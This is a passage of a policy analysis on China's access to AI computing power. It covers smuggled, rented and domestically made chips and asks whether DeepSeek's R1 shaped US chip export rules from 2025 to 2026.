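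The gap in new production is far wider. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites estimates from the Institute for Progress that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, while US production would reach 6.89 million. Huawei's output would be about 1 to 2 percent of US production.

It is less clear whether the gap in usable compute has grown. In April 2026 Epoch AI guessed, with low confidence, that it had not changed much, and thought this was why the gap in capability had not changed much either. Epoch thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years and could widen as American companies open data centres with millions of chips each. Tang Jie of Z.ai had already said that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening.

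### How a company with less compute can stay close

At the rate of progress RAND uses, ten times the compute would give a lead of about 27 months, but most leading Chinese models have trailed by only four to eight months, which leaves a difference of about 20 months to explain.

Much of it probably comes from going second, because a follower can skip some experiments once it knows what worked. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. R1 is another example. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 4 × 10^24 operations in total and guesses, very roughly, that o1 took ten times as many.

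But copying has limits, because a company that learns a rival's method on the day of release still has to run its own training. That may take three months, and by then the rival has moved on. American companies can also copy Chinese ones more easily than the reverse, because Chinese companies publish more. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend several times as much on experiments as on final training runs, so they evidently can't copy everything they need.

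A company can also design its models to need less hardware. V4-Pro compresses what it stores about earlier tokens more heavily than DeepSeek's previous models did, and part of its attention system reads only the most relevant entries. For a text of one million tokens, it needs 27 percent as much arithmetic per token as V3.2 and 10 percent as much memory for earlier tokens.

DeepSeek also dropped V3's four-server limit on the experts for each token. In V4, the software divides the experts into small groups. While a chip calculates with one group, data for the next group is already arriving. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this hides the communication completely as long as:

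operations per second ÷ bytes exchanged per second ≤ 6,144

Each gigabyte per second of link speed is therefore enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second. The H800's links between servers carry about 50 gigabytes per second, enough for about 307 trillion operations per second. That is slightly less than the roughly 340 trillion that each chip averaged in V3's training, by the same rule of thumb as before. The weakness that Nvidia built into the H800 would be a fairly mild handicap for a model like V4.

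These savings narrow the gap only if American companies don't make similar ones. Epoch AI doubted that companies short of compute innovate faster overall. Such companies have more reason to try risky designs, but richer ones can test more ideas and pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. Epoch thought that training on the outputs of stronger models helped most, and might shrink a tenfold gap several-fold. A fourfold reduction would leave a 2.5-fold gap, or about 11 months at RAND's rate instead of 27. That is still longer than most measured lags, but much closer to them.

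### Where the chips come from

The most complete count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which covers purchases and rentals up to early 2026. It converts every chip into H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
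| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The conversion undervalues chips that are better at running models than at training them. China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, for example, but they count as only 224,000 H100s. In a follow-up for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino instead estimated how much compute China's AI industry would need for the work it was doing, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two analysts did not compare numbers until both had finished, but Corvino warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to match.

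### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of the compute physically in China, and about as much as Elon Musk's xAI had at the time.

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways and combined the results. First, it added up known cases of chips that had gone missing or had allegedly been diverted, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted the total down for false allegations and up for undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sold, which gave about 700,000.

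The biggest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI used a range of 10 to 80 percent, across which the estimate varies eightfold. Two cases make up nine-tenths of the known total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, but the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres seem to hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported.

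Other estimates support the same conclusion but are not fully independent. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at about 140,000 chips. ChinaTalk based its figure on that estimate, and Epoch AI modelled its count of dealers on CNAS's method.

The largest figure comes from SemiAnalysis, which says in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip draws 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about 750,000 to 1.1 million chips. Many would be Blackwells, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the total in H100-equivalents would probably be well above Epoch AI's median estimate. However, SemiAnalysis was writing almost a year after Epoch AI, and smuggling had continued in the meantime.

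Its public evidence comes from trade statistics. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it sent the product. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures as Taiwanese, but not in Taiwan's figures for exports to China. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. Some of this is ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers are that expensive.

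They count at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would buy 220,000 chips, which would draw less than half a gigawatt. Most of the 1.5-gigawatt estimate must therefore be based on earlier years and on data that SemiAnalysis sells. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

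The Supermicro servers cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, so Epoch AI's median estimate implies purchases of about $12 billion by the end of 2025. Amodei thought a country probably couldn't hide $10 billion in purchases. He was right that smuggling on this scale would not stay secret, but the chips still seem to have reached China.

### Rented chips

For most of this period, Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia chips in other countries and use them remotely, because the controls restricted where chips were shipped, not who used them. The biggest item in ChinaTalk's estimate is a cluster involving Oracle and ByteDance in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Alibaba also used Nvidia chips in Johor through an operator called Speedmatrix, according to New York Times reporting cited by The Business Times.

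Estimates of this route agree fairly well. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites Sigrid Wang, an analyst at the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research, as saying that overseas data centres supplied about 30 percent of Chinese companies' AI compute. ChinaTalk's count was 36 percent. Before the US restricted such rentals in November 2026, the Institute for Progress projected that rented compute would reach about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. The projected one-year increase is almost as large as the total for all the chips physically in China by early 2026.

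The delay in sending data over long distances seems unlikely to stop Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk thought it might. The chips in a training run exchange data with one another inside the data centre, while the developers in China mostly send instructions and receive results. A reader made this point under the ChinaTalk article and suggested that Chinese rules on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

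White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in the summer of 2026 that Moonshot had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. His claim was part of a wider US allegation that Moonshot had used export-controlled hardware to develop Kimi K3, Yu (2026) reported in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*. By then, Moonshot was looking for more Blackwell chips for K4, a much larger model, according to Chen (2026) in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*.

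### Chinese-made chips

According to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and was on course to ship 805,000 in 2025. These numbers are much higher than China could have reached by itself, because Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, from TSMC in violation of the export controls.

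The memory in Huawei's chips was also foreign. China had bought 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips. Samsung supplied 7 million of those stacks in the four weeks between the announcement of the December 2024 memory rule and its compliance deadline. Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025. The Chinese memory maker CXMT could make about 2 million stacks in 2026, which would limit Huawei to 250,000 to 300,000 chips. With enough memory, Huawei could have made more than 5 million.

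Huawei itself had a more ambitious plan, to ship 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, according to a Reuters report cited by ChinaTalk. If it did, SemiAnalysis was too pessimistic about the memory shortage, but Huawei would still be far behind. ChinaTalk estimated that the year's planned output would equal about one week of American production, after adjusting for quality. The Hudson Institute says the 950PR still lags Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, and that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's.

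Software is another handicap. Most developers run open-weight models with a program called vLLM, which works best on Nvidia chips. Huawei users need a separate add-on that rewrites large parts of vLLM and supports only some of its features, depending on the version, according to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascend chips. There has been progress since DeepSeek's failed run. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of all the V4 models' parameters on a Huawei cluster, although this is easier than pretraining such a model from scratch. Huawei said in September 2026 that its next AI chip would be ready in early 2027, nine months ahead of schedule.

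Chinese chips have gained a large share of their home market. Nvidia held about 90 percent of it before the controls, according to Epoch AI, and Wang put its share at 55 percent in 2025. Chinese chips are still in short supply. SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's AI chips, was running at 98 percent of capacity in November 2026, and DeepSeek and other buyers faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips, according to Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank.

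### What Chinese companies said in November 2026

The new limits on renting took effect on 19 November. The day before, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that reduced access to advanced computing power could delay a future version of its Hunyuan model, and that "it sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for new data centres. Executives often blame outside events for slow growth, but both statements were unwelcome news for shareholders.

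The unnamed sources in The Business Times said Moonshot expected the most severe disruption, with a year or more between major releases if it lost all its overseas compute. Ho thought start-ups like Moonshot were the most exposed because they would have to rent from Chinese rivals that own data centres.

The supply of rented chips reacted quickly. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in South-east Asia, and banks stopped work on a $480 million loan for chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance. The price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The fall is consistent with Chinese customers leaving the market, but AI shares were falling at the same time and other demand may have weakened too.

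Beijing is responsible for part of the shortage. In December 2025, Washington agreed to let Chinese companies buy the H200, a Hopper chip with the H100's processing speed and more memory. Conditions on the American approvals delayed the first shipments, according to Deccan Herald. But by November 2026, some 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, Kok and colleagues report. That is more compute than ChinaTalk thought smugglers had brought into China in total.

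### Can the controls leak and still bind?

In early 2025 CSIS said that for its controls to succeed, the US had to prevent large-scale smuggling and stop Huawei and SMIC from offering a workable alternative to Nvidia and TSMC. The US has clearly failed to prevent smuggling, but it has done much better so far at preventing a workable alternative, since Huawei still can't supply enough chips even for DeepSeek alone.

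Critics of the export controls correctly point to leaks, and supporters correctly point to shortages. Smuggling is itself evidence that the rules limit supply, because buyers pay smugglers only when they can't get enough good chips legally. In the three months after the US restricted the H20 in April 2025, smugglers sold more than $1 billion worth of AI chips, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Epoch AI.

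Export controls make chips more expensive even when smugglers evade them. Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the same budget buys half to two-thirds as many. Nvidia also doesn't service them, which matters more in a large cluster than in a small one. These problems are a nuisance for a company like DeepSeek, which could pretrain V4 on about 10,000 old chips. They are a much bigger obstacle to running a leading model for hundreds of millions of people or doing as many experiments as OpenAI.

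China as a whole already has the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, so Amodei's aim of keeping it from getting millions of chips now looks doubtful. But as far as anyone can tell, no single Chinese AI company has millions of chips, and Amodei was mainly concerned with the huge clusters needed to train the most powerful models.

Up to mid-2026 the evidence fits a steady handicap better than a growing one. Epoch AI's guess that the compute gap had barely changed matches a lag that mostly stayed between four and eight months. The limits on renting are a harder test, because they threaten the largest of China's four sources. If Chinese companies lost all the rented chips in ChinaTalk's count and replaced none of them, they would have 64 percent of their former compute. At RAND's rate of progress that would cost them:

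8 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.64) ≈ 5 months

The real loss will probably be smaller, since companies can apply for licences, find new smugglers or wait for Huawei's chips. American companies have also become better at blocking distillation, so even if the lag grows by five months in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of that came from the loss of chips.

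## How did US chip rules change after R1, and was DeepSeek the cause?

The rule on rented chips that worried Tencent and Alibaba in November 2026 was the toughest US step on AI chips since R1's release. Most of the earlier decisions had loosened the controls. The US began requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, but over the next four months it dropped the diffusion framework and let H20 sales resume in return for a share of the revenue. In January 2026 it opened the way for sales of the H200, a much faster chip. DeepSeek probably contributed to the H20 licence requirement, but there is little evidence that it caused any of the other decisions.

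In the table below, a link to DeepSeek counts as documented if the officials who made the decision gave DeepSeek as a reason. It is plausible if people pushing for the decision cited DeepSeek and the timing fits. It is absent if the decision came before R1 or the evidence points to other causes.

| Date | Decision | Effect | Idea older than R1? | Link to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | Diffusion framework | Tighter | Yes | Absent |
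| 9 April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Tighter | Yes, from mid-2024 or earlier | Plausible |
| 13 May 2025 | End of the diffusion framework | Looser | Yes, Nvidia opposed it from the start | Absent |
| July 2025 | Return of H20 sales | Looser | No | Absent |
| August 2025 | 15 percent government share of H20 sales | Looser | No | Absent |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | H200 licences, with a 25 percent charge | Looser | No | Absent |
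| 31 May 2026 | Guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | Tighter in practice | Yes, from 2023 | Absent |
| 19 November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Tighter | Yes, from 2024 | Absent |

The clearest government response to DeepSeek was an inquiry. By 31 January 2025, Trump officials were looking into whether DeepSeek had bought banned Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore, according to a Bloomberg story in Fortune (2025).

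### The diffusion framework

BIS issued the diffusion framework, which extended chip licensing to much of the world, a week before R1's release. V3 had only recently been released. On 2 January, a week after V3's release, the House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote to the Commerce Department about the planned rule. On 9 January, a Bloomberg story in Fortune (2025) described the plan as a final push by the Biden administration after years of curbs on China and Russia.

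Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the framework, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). BIS dropped the framework two days before the deadline. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, BIS said it stifled innovation, was too complex and damaged US diplomatic relations. Chip companies and allied governments had made similar complaints.

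The losing side in this dispute cited DeepSeek as a reason to strengthen the framework. Warren and Hawley (2025), a Democratic and a Republican senator, made this argument in a letter to Howard Lutnick on 3 February, shortly before he became commerce secretary. A stronger framework seemed possible for a while, as Fortune (2025) reported later that month that some Trump officials were discussing tighter limits on the number of AI chips companies could export worldwide without a licence.

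Dropping the framework also created a new problem, because the framework had absorbed an earlier requirement that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries get a licence to buy advanced chips. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, told senators that once BIS stopped enforcing the framework, subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia and Singapore could apparently buy servers full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and had been doing so for months. On 31 May 2026 BIS clarified in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that they still needed a licence, under a requirement dating from November 2023. The guidance fixed a side effect of dropping the framework and had no visible connection with DeepSeek.

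### Who wanted to restrict the H20, and when

Officials were discussing limits on the H20 well before R1. In late January 2025, Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told Reuters that the topic had come up among high-level officials for more than half a year, adding that "DeepSeek highlights it" (Arab News, *Trump officials discussing tightening curbs on Nvidia’s China sales, sources say*). Biden administration staff had recommended restricting the chip, but their superiors left office without doing so (The Edge Malaysia, *Trump officials discuss tighter curbs on Nvidia’s China sales*).

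Trump's wider review of export controls wasn't a response to R1 either. He ordered it on 20 January, the day R1 came out, when few people in Washington could have tried the model.

DeepSeek brought the old proposal new supporters and much more attention. On 29 January John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the leading Republican and Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, asked the national security adviser to consider a control on the H20. They cited DeepSeek and rejected the argument that its success had discredited export controls. Five days later, Warren and Hawley called DeepSeek "an export control failure" and asked Lutnick to restrict the H20 and similar chips. RAND also argued for restrictions that week, as did Anthropic in March.

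Some of these people misunderstood how DeepSeek had used the chip. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote that DeepSeek's model had "made extensive use" of the H20. In July, again writing for the House Select Committee on China (2025), Moolenaar claimed that H20s had directly enabled R1's development. Senator Jeanne Shaheen likewise wrote that DeepSeek had used H20s to develop its model. But in September, DeepSeek reported that it had used H800s for training, not H20s.

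DeepSeek may well have used H20s to serve R1 to its customers. The committee reported in April 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 30,000 of them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025). But SemiAnalysis's earlier estimate implied the same number, so the committee's figure probably isn't independent of it.

The argument for banning the H20 was stronger for running models than for training them, because the chip is well suited to running reasoning models. Warren and Hawley argued that computing power mattered at least as much for running models as for training them, and that the H20 would determine how quickly China could use AI in its military and surveillance systems. OpenAI's o1 had already given officials a reason to think this way in September 2024, but R1 made the point more urgent because China now had its own reasoning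 model to run.

R1 also increased Chinese demand for the H20. Nellis reported for Reuters that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were ordering more of the chips because customers wanted DeepSeek's cheap models. Chinese companies bought $16 billion worth in the first three months of 2025, partly because they expected a ban. At about $1.2 billion a week, those purchases gave officials who wanted to restrict the H20 a good reason to act quickly.

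### The licence requirement of April 2025

The government told Nvidia on 9 April that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would remain indefinitely. It cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). A Commerce Department spokesperson said the department was carrying out Trump's directive to protect national and economic security. Neither explanation mentioned DeepSeek. The requirement also covered AMD's MI308. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and orders, and AMD up to $800 million.

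The supercomputer reason could still have been connected to DeepSeek. An existing US rule forbids supplying chips for Chinese supercomputers above a certain size, which Moolenaar's July letter puts at 200 quadrillion operations per second, or about 4,550 H20s. In April, Reuters quoted a group that said Tencent had very likely broken the rule with H20s, and that the cluster used to train DeepSeek's V3 probably broke it too (Fidelity carried the story as *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*). But V3's cluster consisted of H800s, so the accusation against DeepSeek was a poor reason to restrict the H20.

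Nvidia lobbied against the restriction and may briefly have succeeded. Feng and Allyn (2025) reported for NPR in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* that the White House had paused the plan after Jensen Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's Florida club. One of their sources said Nvidia had promised to invest in American data centres. The story came out on 9 April, the same day the government told Nvidia about the licence requirement. Either the sources' information was out of date or the White House reversed its decision twice in about a week.

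Feng and Allyn's sources also said that the restriction had been in preparation for months and was ready to take effect that week. A staff shortage at BIS had delayed it. At the end of January, Bloomberg's sources had thought any decision was far off, but it came ten weeks later. DeepSeek and the trade war with China are both possible reasons it came sooner than expected, since people in the industry expected the trade war to include controls on the H20.

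The best evidence that DeepSeek influenced the rules comes from Lutnick's confirmation hearing on 29 January. He told senators that Nvidia's chips "drive their DeepSeek model" and that "It's got to end", according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn’t ‘Above Board’* (2025). Ten weeks later, his department restricted the H20. But he was complaining about companies that evaded the rules, and DeepSeek could buy H20s legally. He also said DeepSeek had shown that export controls without tariffs were like a game of whack-a-mole, according to the Washington Examiner's *Takeaways from Lutnick confirmation hearing for commerce secretary*. Someone who believes that may want tariffs more than another chip ban.

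The House committee published its report on DeepSeek too late to have prompted the decision, though officials may have known about it in advance. House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) is dated 16 April, a week after the government contacted Nvidia.

On this evidence, DeepSeek probably made an existing proposal a higher priority. The US might well have restricted the H20 in 2025 without R1, because staff had already recommended it and the trade war was escalating. But months of letters and hearings about DeepSeek very likely had some influence on an administration that had just begun reviewing its export controls.

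### Why the administration reversed it

On 14 July 2025 Nvidia said it would apply to resume H20 sales. US officials said lifting the controls was part of an agreement with Beijing, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025). A group of former officials and researchers called the decision a strategic misstep. Moolenaar asked Lutnick to explain what had changed since April.

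DeepSeek released a better version of R1 in May, so if its success had been the main reason for restricting the H20, that reason was at least as strong in July. But relations with China had changed, because the two governments were now negotiating a truce in the trade war.

Nvidia argued that the concession would do little harm because selling H20s would keep China using American technology and help pay for the next generation of chips. Moolenaar accepted the basic premise but thought it missed the point of the controls, which was to keep American parts out of China's military. He also thought the H20 should be compared with the chips Chinese companies could make in large numbers, rather than with Nvidia's better chips. The head of BIS had estimated that Huawei could make only about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. Moolenaar proposed a limit that would rise as Chinese technology improved and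 allow only chips slightly better than China's own.

The trade talks explain the timing of the reversal better than Nvidia's lobbying does, since Nvidia had been lobbying all along. Its lobbying may explain why the US was willing to trade away this particular chip. Nobody has published an account of the negotiations, so we can't determine more exactly how much each contributed. But Chinese pressure could evidently change US rules without much help from Nvidia. According to Feith, the administration shelved a separate rule later in 2025 after Beijing threatened retaliation. That rule would have extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any foreign business in which they owned at least a 50% stake.

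In August the US agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell the H20 and MI308 in China in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). At the pace of early 2025, when Chinese companies bought $16 billion of H20s in three months, the government would have received $2.4 billion a quarter. The deal gave the government a financial interest in the sale of chips it had called a security risk in April. Democrats on the House Select Committee on China (2025) had already warned that allies might stop taking US requests for export controls seriously if Washington used its own controls as bargaining tools.

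### The H200 and the 25 percent charge

Trump went much further on 8 December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 is about as fast as the H800 that trained V3, but doesn't have the H800's slower links between chips. In early 2025 Warren and Hawley had blamed H800 sales for DeepSeek's success, and within a year the administration was ready to license a better chip.

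BIS put the change into effect in January 2026. Until then it had normally refused applications to sell such chips to China, and now it would consider them case by case. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) set three main conditions:

- The sale must not reduce the chip production available to US customers.
- The Chinese buyer must have procedures for complying with the rules, including checks on its own customers.
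- An independent laboratory in the US must test the product.

The laboratory test also gives the government a way to collect its money. Trump had said the US would receive 25 percent of the profits, according to MeriTalk's *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China*. The chips would presumably be subject to a 25 percent tariff when they entered the US for testing, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). Taxing the chips as they enter avoids the US Constitution's ban on export taxes. A tariff normally applies to the value of the goods, so it would cost Nvidia considerably more than a quarter of its profit.

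People gave several reasons for the decision:

- Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.
- A person familiar with the discussions said Trump saw little security risk because Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). Officials had considered everything from selling no AI chips to flooding the Chinese market in order to overwhelm Huawei.
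- Some officials thought the earlier controls had given market share to rivals without meaningfully slowing Chinese AI, according to Invezz's *US may allow Nvidia H200 chip exports to China, report says* (2025), which was summarising a report by Semafor.
- Senators blamed Nvidia's influence. In a letter to Lutnick published by the Senate Banking Committee, they pointed to reports of personal lobbying by Huang and a donation towards Trump's ballroom.

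If DeepSeek influenced the rule changes, it most likely did so through the view that the controls had not slowed China. R1 was the best-known example of Chinese progress and may have persuaded some officials of this. But that view comes from a second-hand report of anonymous opinions, which doesn't name DeepSeek. The evidence about Huawei is more specific, but offering a comparable system doesn't mean Huawei can make many of them.

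Moolenaar again used DeepSeek to argue for the opposite policy. According to the House Select Committee on China, he wrote to Lutnick in January 2026 that internal Nvidia documents showed the company had given DeepSeek extensive technical support. He wanted BIS to strictly enforce its ban on military use, even if this stopped H200 sales altogether.

For several months, hardly any of the chips reached China anyway. When a senator asked Lutnick in April about sales of top-quality chips to China, he replied, "They have not bought any as of today" (Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn't sending China 'best chips' despite Chinese demand*). Legis1 reported that the first official confirmation that H200s were shipping came at a House hearing on 14 July. But many were still held up in Hong Kong in November, with Beijing restricting the chip more tightly than Washington was.

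### Remote access took almost two years

The handling of rented computing power suggests that R1 did not create a general demand in Washington for tighter chip rules. It would have been an easy place to start, because lawmakers already had a bill. In September 2024, four months before R1, the House passed the first version of the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips used over a network. The Senate did not vote on it. The Biden administration then included a restriction on remote access in its final round of rules, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025 without a replacement.

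Republican representative Michael Lawler reintroduced the bill in 2025, and the House passed it in January 2026. In June, Feith told the Senate that officials had acknowledged the problem for years but never dealt with it. The US closed the gap 22 months after R1's release.

The rule finally came out during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in early November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, but was back in the job by the end of the month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

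Accounts of the delay differ. Rhodium Group's research note *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December) cites reports that Commerce paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS. Commerce and the Justice Department said in a joint statement that Commerce began investigating in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed's sites the next month, and that the Justice Department then took the lead. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025, but the US government didn't add the company to its list of restricted buyers until 23 November 2026, 17 months later.

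*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the remote-access rule the first policy response to the scandal. But officials can hardly have written such a detailed rule from scratch in a week or two, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggests that people had been expecting it. The scandal probably determined when it came out. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions. Unusually, BIS also said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which strongly suggests that Commerce had lost control of the issue.

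The rule applies to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. It uses the same processing score as the older chip rules and sets the limit at a total of 12 million, as explained in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). With the H100's score of about 15,800, that comes to:

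12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have a combined score of about 32 million. Renting that many in one place would now require a licence. On 760 of them, pretraining would have taken almost five months instead of 54 days. R1's reinforcement learning used 512 H800s, which score about 8 million in total, so a Chinese company that already had a strong pretrained model could still rent enough chips to repeat that step without a licence.

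To prevent companies from staying below the limit by renting from several sites, the rule adds up the computing power of data centres that are linked to work as one. It also applies when a data centre changes customers after receiving its chips. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule also requires companies to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is American. It makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. In the same rule, BIS formally abolished most of the diffusion framework, which it had stopped enforcing 18 months earlier.

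The diffusion framework had already extended licensing to countries like Singapore before R1. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi renewed the request for strict licensing in Singapore in their January 2025 letter about DeepSeek, but the administration ignored it for almost two years. A scandal at a different company then made it politically difficult to wait any longer, so the eventual change was not simply a delayed effect of DeepSeek.

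Chinese companies can still legally get around the new restrictions by building data centres inside the US and using them from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues.

### Why policy moved both ways

People who used DeepSeek to argue for tighter chip rules were often disappointed:

| What they asked for | Who and when | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A restriction on the H20 | Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, Warren and Hawley, early 2025 | The administration imposed it in April 2025 and reversed it in July |
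| A stronger diffusion framework | Warren and Hawley, February 2025 | BIS dropped the framework in May 2025 |
| Strict licensing for Singapore unless it cracked down on diversion | Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, January 2025 | BIS required licences in November 2026 |
| No return to H20 sales | Moolenaar and Shaheen, 2025 | The government took a 15 percent share of the sales |
| Strict enforcement of the H200 conditions, even if it ended sales | Moolenaar, January 2026 | H200s were shipping by July 2026 |

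Most of these people were in Congress, but the administration decides which chips need a licence. It can also act quickly. It imposed the H20 licence requirement by notifying Nvidia and AMD, without first publishing a general rule, and needed no vote to reverse it. Members of Congress could write letters and hold hearings, which kept DeepSeek in the news but did not bind anyone.

The administration also used chip rules to pursue a trade agreement, income from chip sales and peace with Beijing, goals that had little to do with the quality of Chinese models. These goals help explain the H20 reversal and may explain the slow response to Megaspeed. Trump suggested in November 2026 that Lutnick might have delayed the restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, and added that he understood both sides. An official with those priorities could have agreed with everything Moolenaar said about DeepSeek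 and still allowed the chip sales.

R1 also could not settle the underlying disagreement between the two camps that Rhodium Group describes in the current debate. Anthropic and many China hawks think AI may soon be able to build its own successors without human help, which could give the leading country a decisive advantage. Until then, they want to keep as much computing power as possible away from China. Huang and his allies expect more gradual progress and would rather keep China dependent on American chips. R1 showed that a Chinese company could come close to the frontier with few chips, but it provided no evidence about either forecast. The balance between the camps shifted with their influence, as it did in November 2026.

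Rhodium estimated how much more computing power would be available in the US than to Chinese companies under each approach. If the US strictly enforced against smuggling and rentals and ended H200 licences, its advantage would double from 6-fold to 12-fold in 2027. At RAND's rate of progress, a doubling is worth about eight months. If Trump instead let Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers, the advantage would peak at 7-fold in 2027 and fall to between 3-fold and 5-fold by 2030. Rhodium thought a muddled policy between the two was most likely, partly because Trump feared Chinese retaliation.

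### The bills before Congress

Several bills would limit the administration's freedom to reverse itself or close gaps that it has left open. In June 2026 Feith listed these among the main ones in the Senate:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Write limits on chip exports into law and make Commerce notify Congress before it approves sensitive licences |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to chips that foreign companies rent over a network |
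| Chip Security Act | Make chip companies build in ways to detect and prevent smuggling |
| MATCH Act | Press Japan and the Netherlands to match US limits on chipmaking equipment, and use US authority over their products if they refuse |
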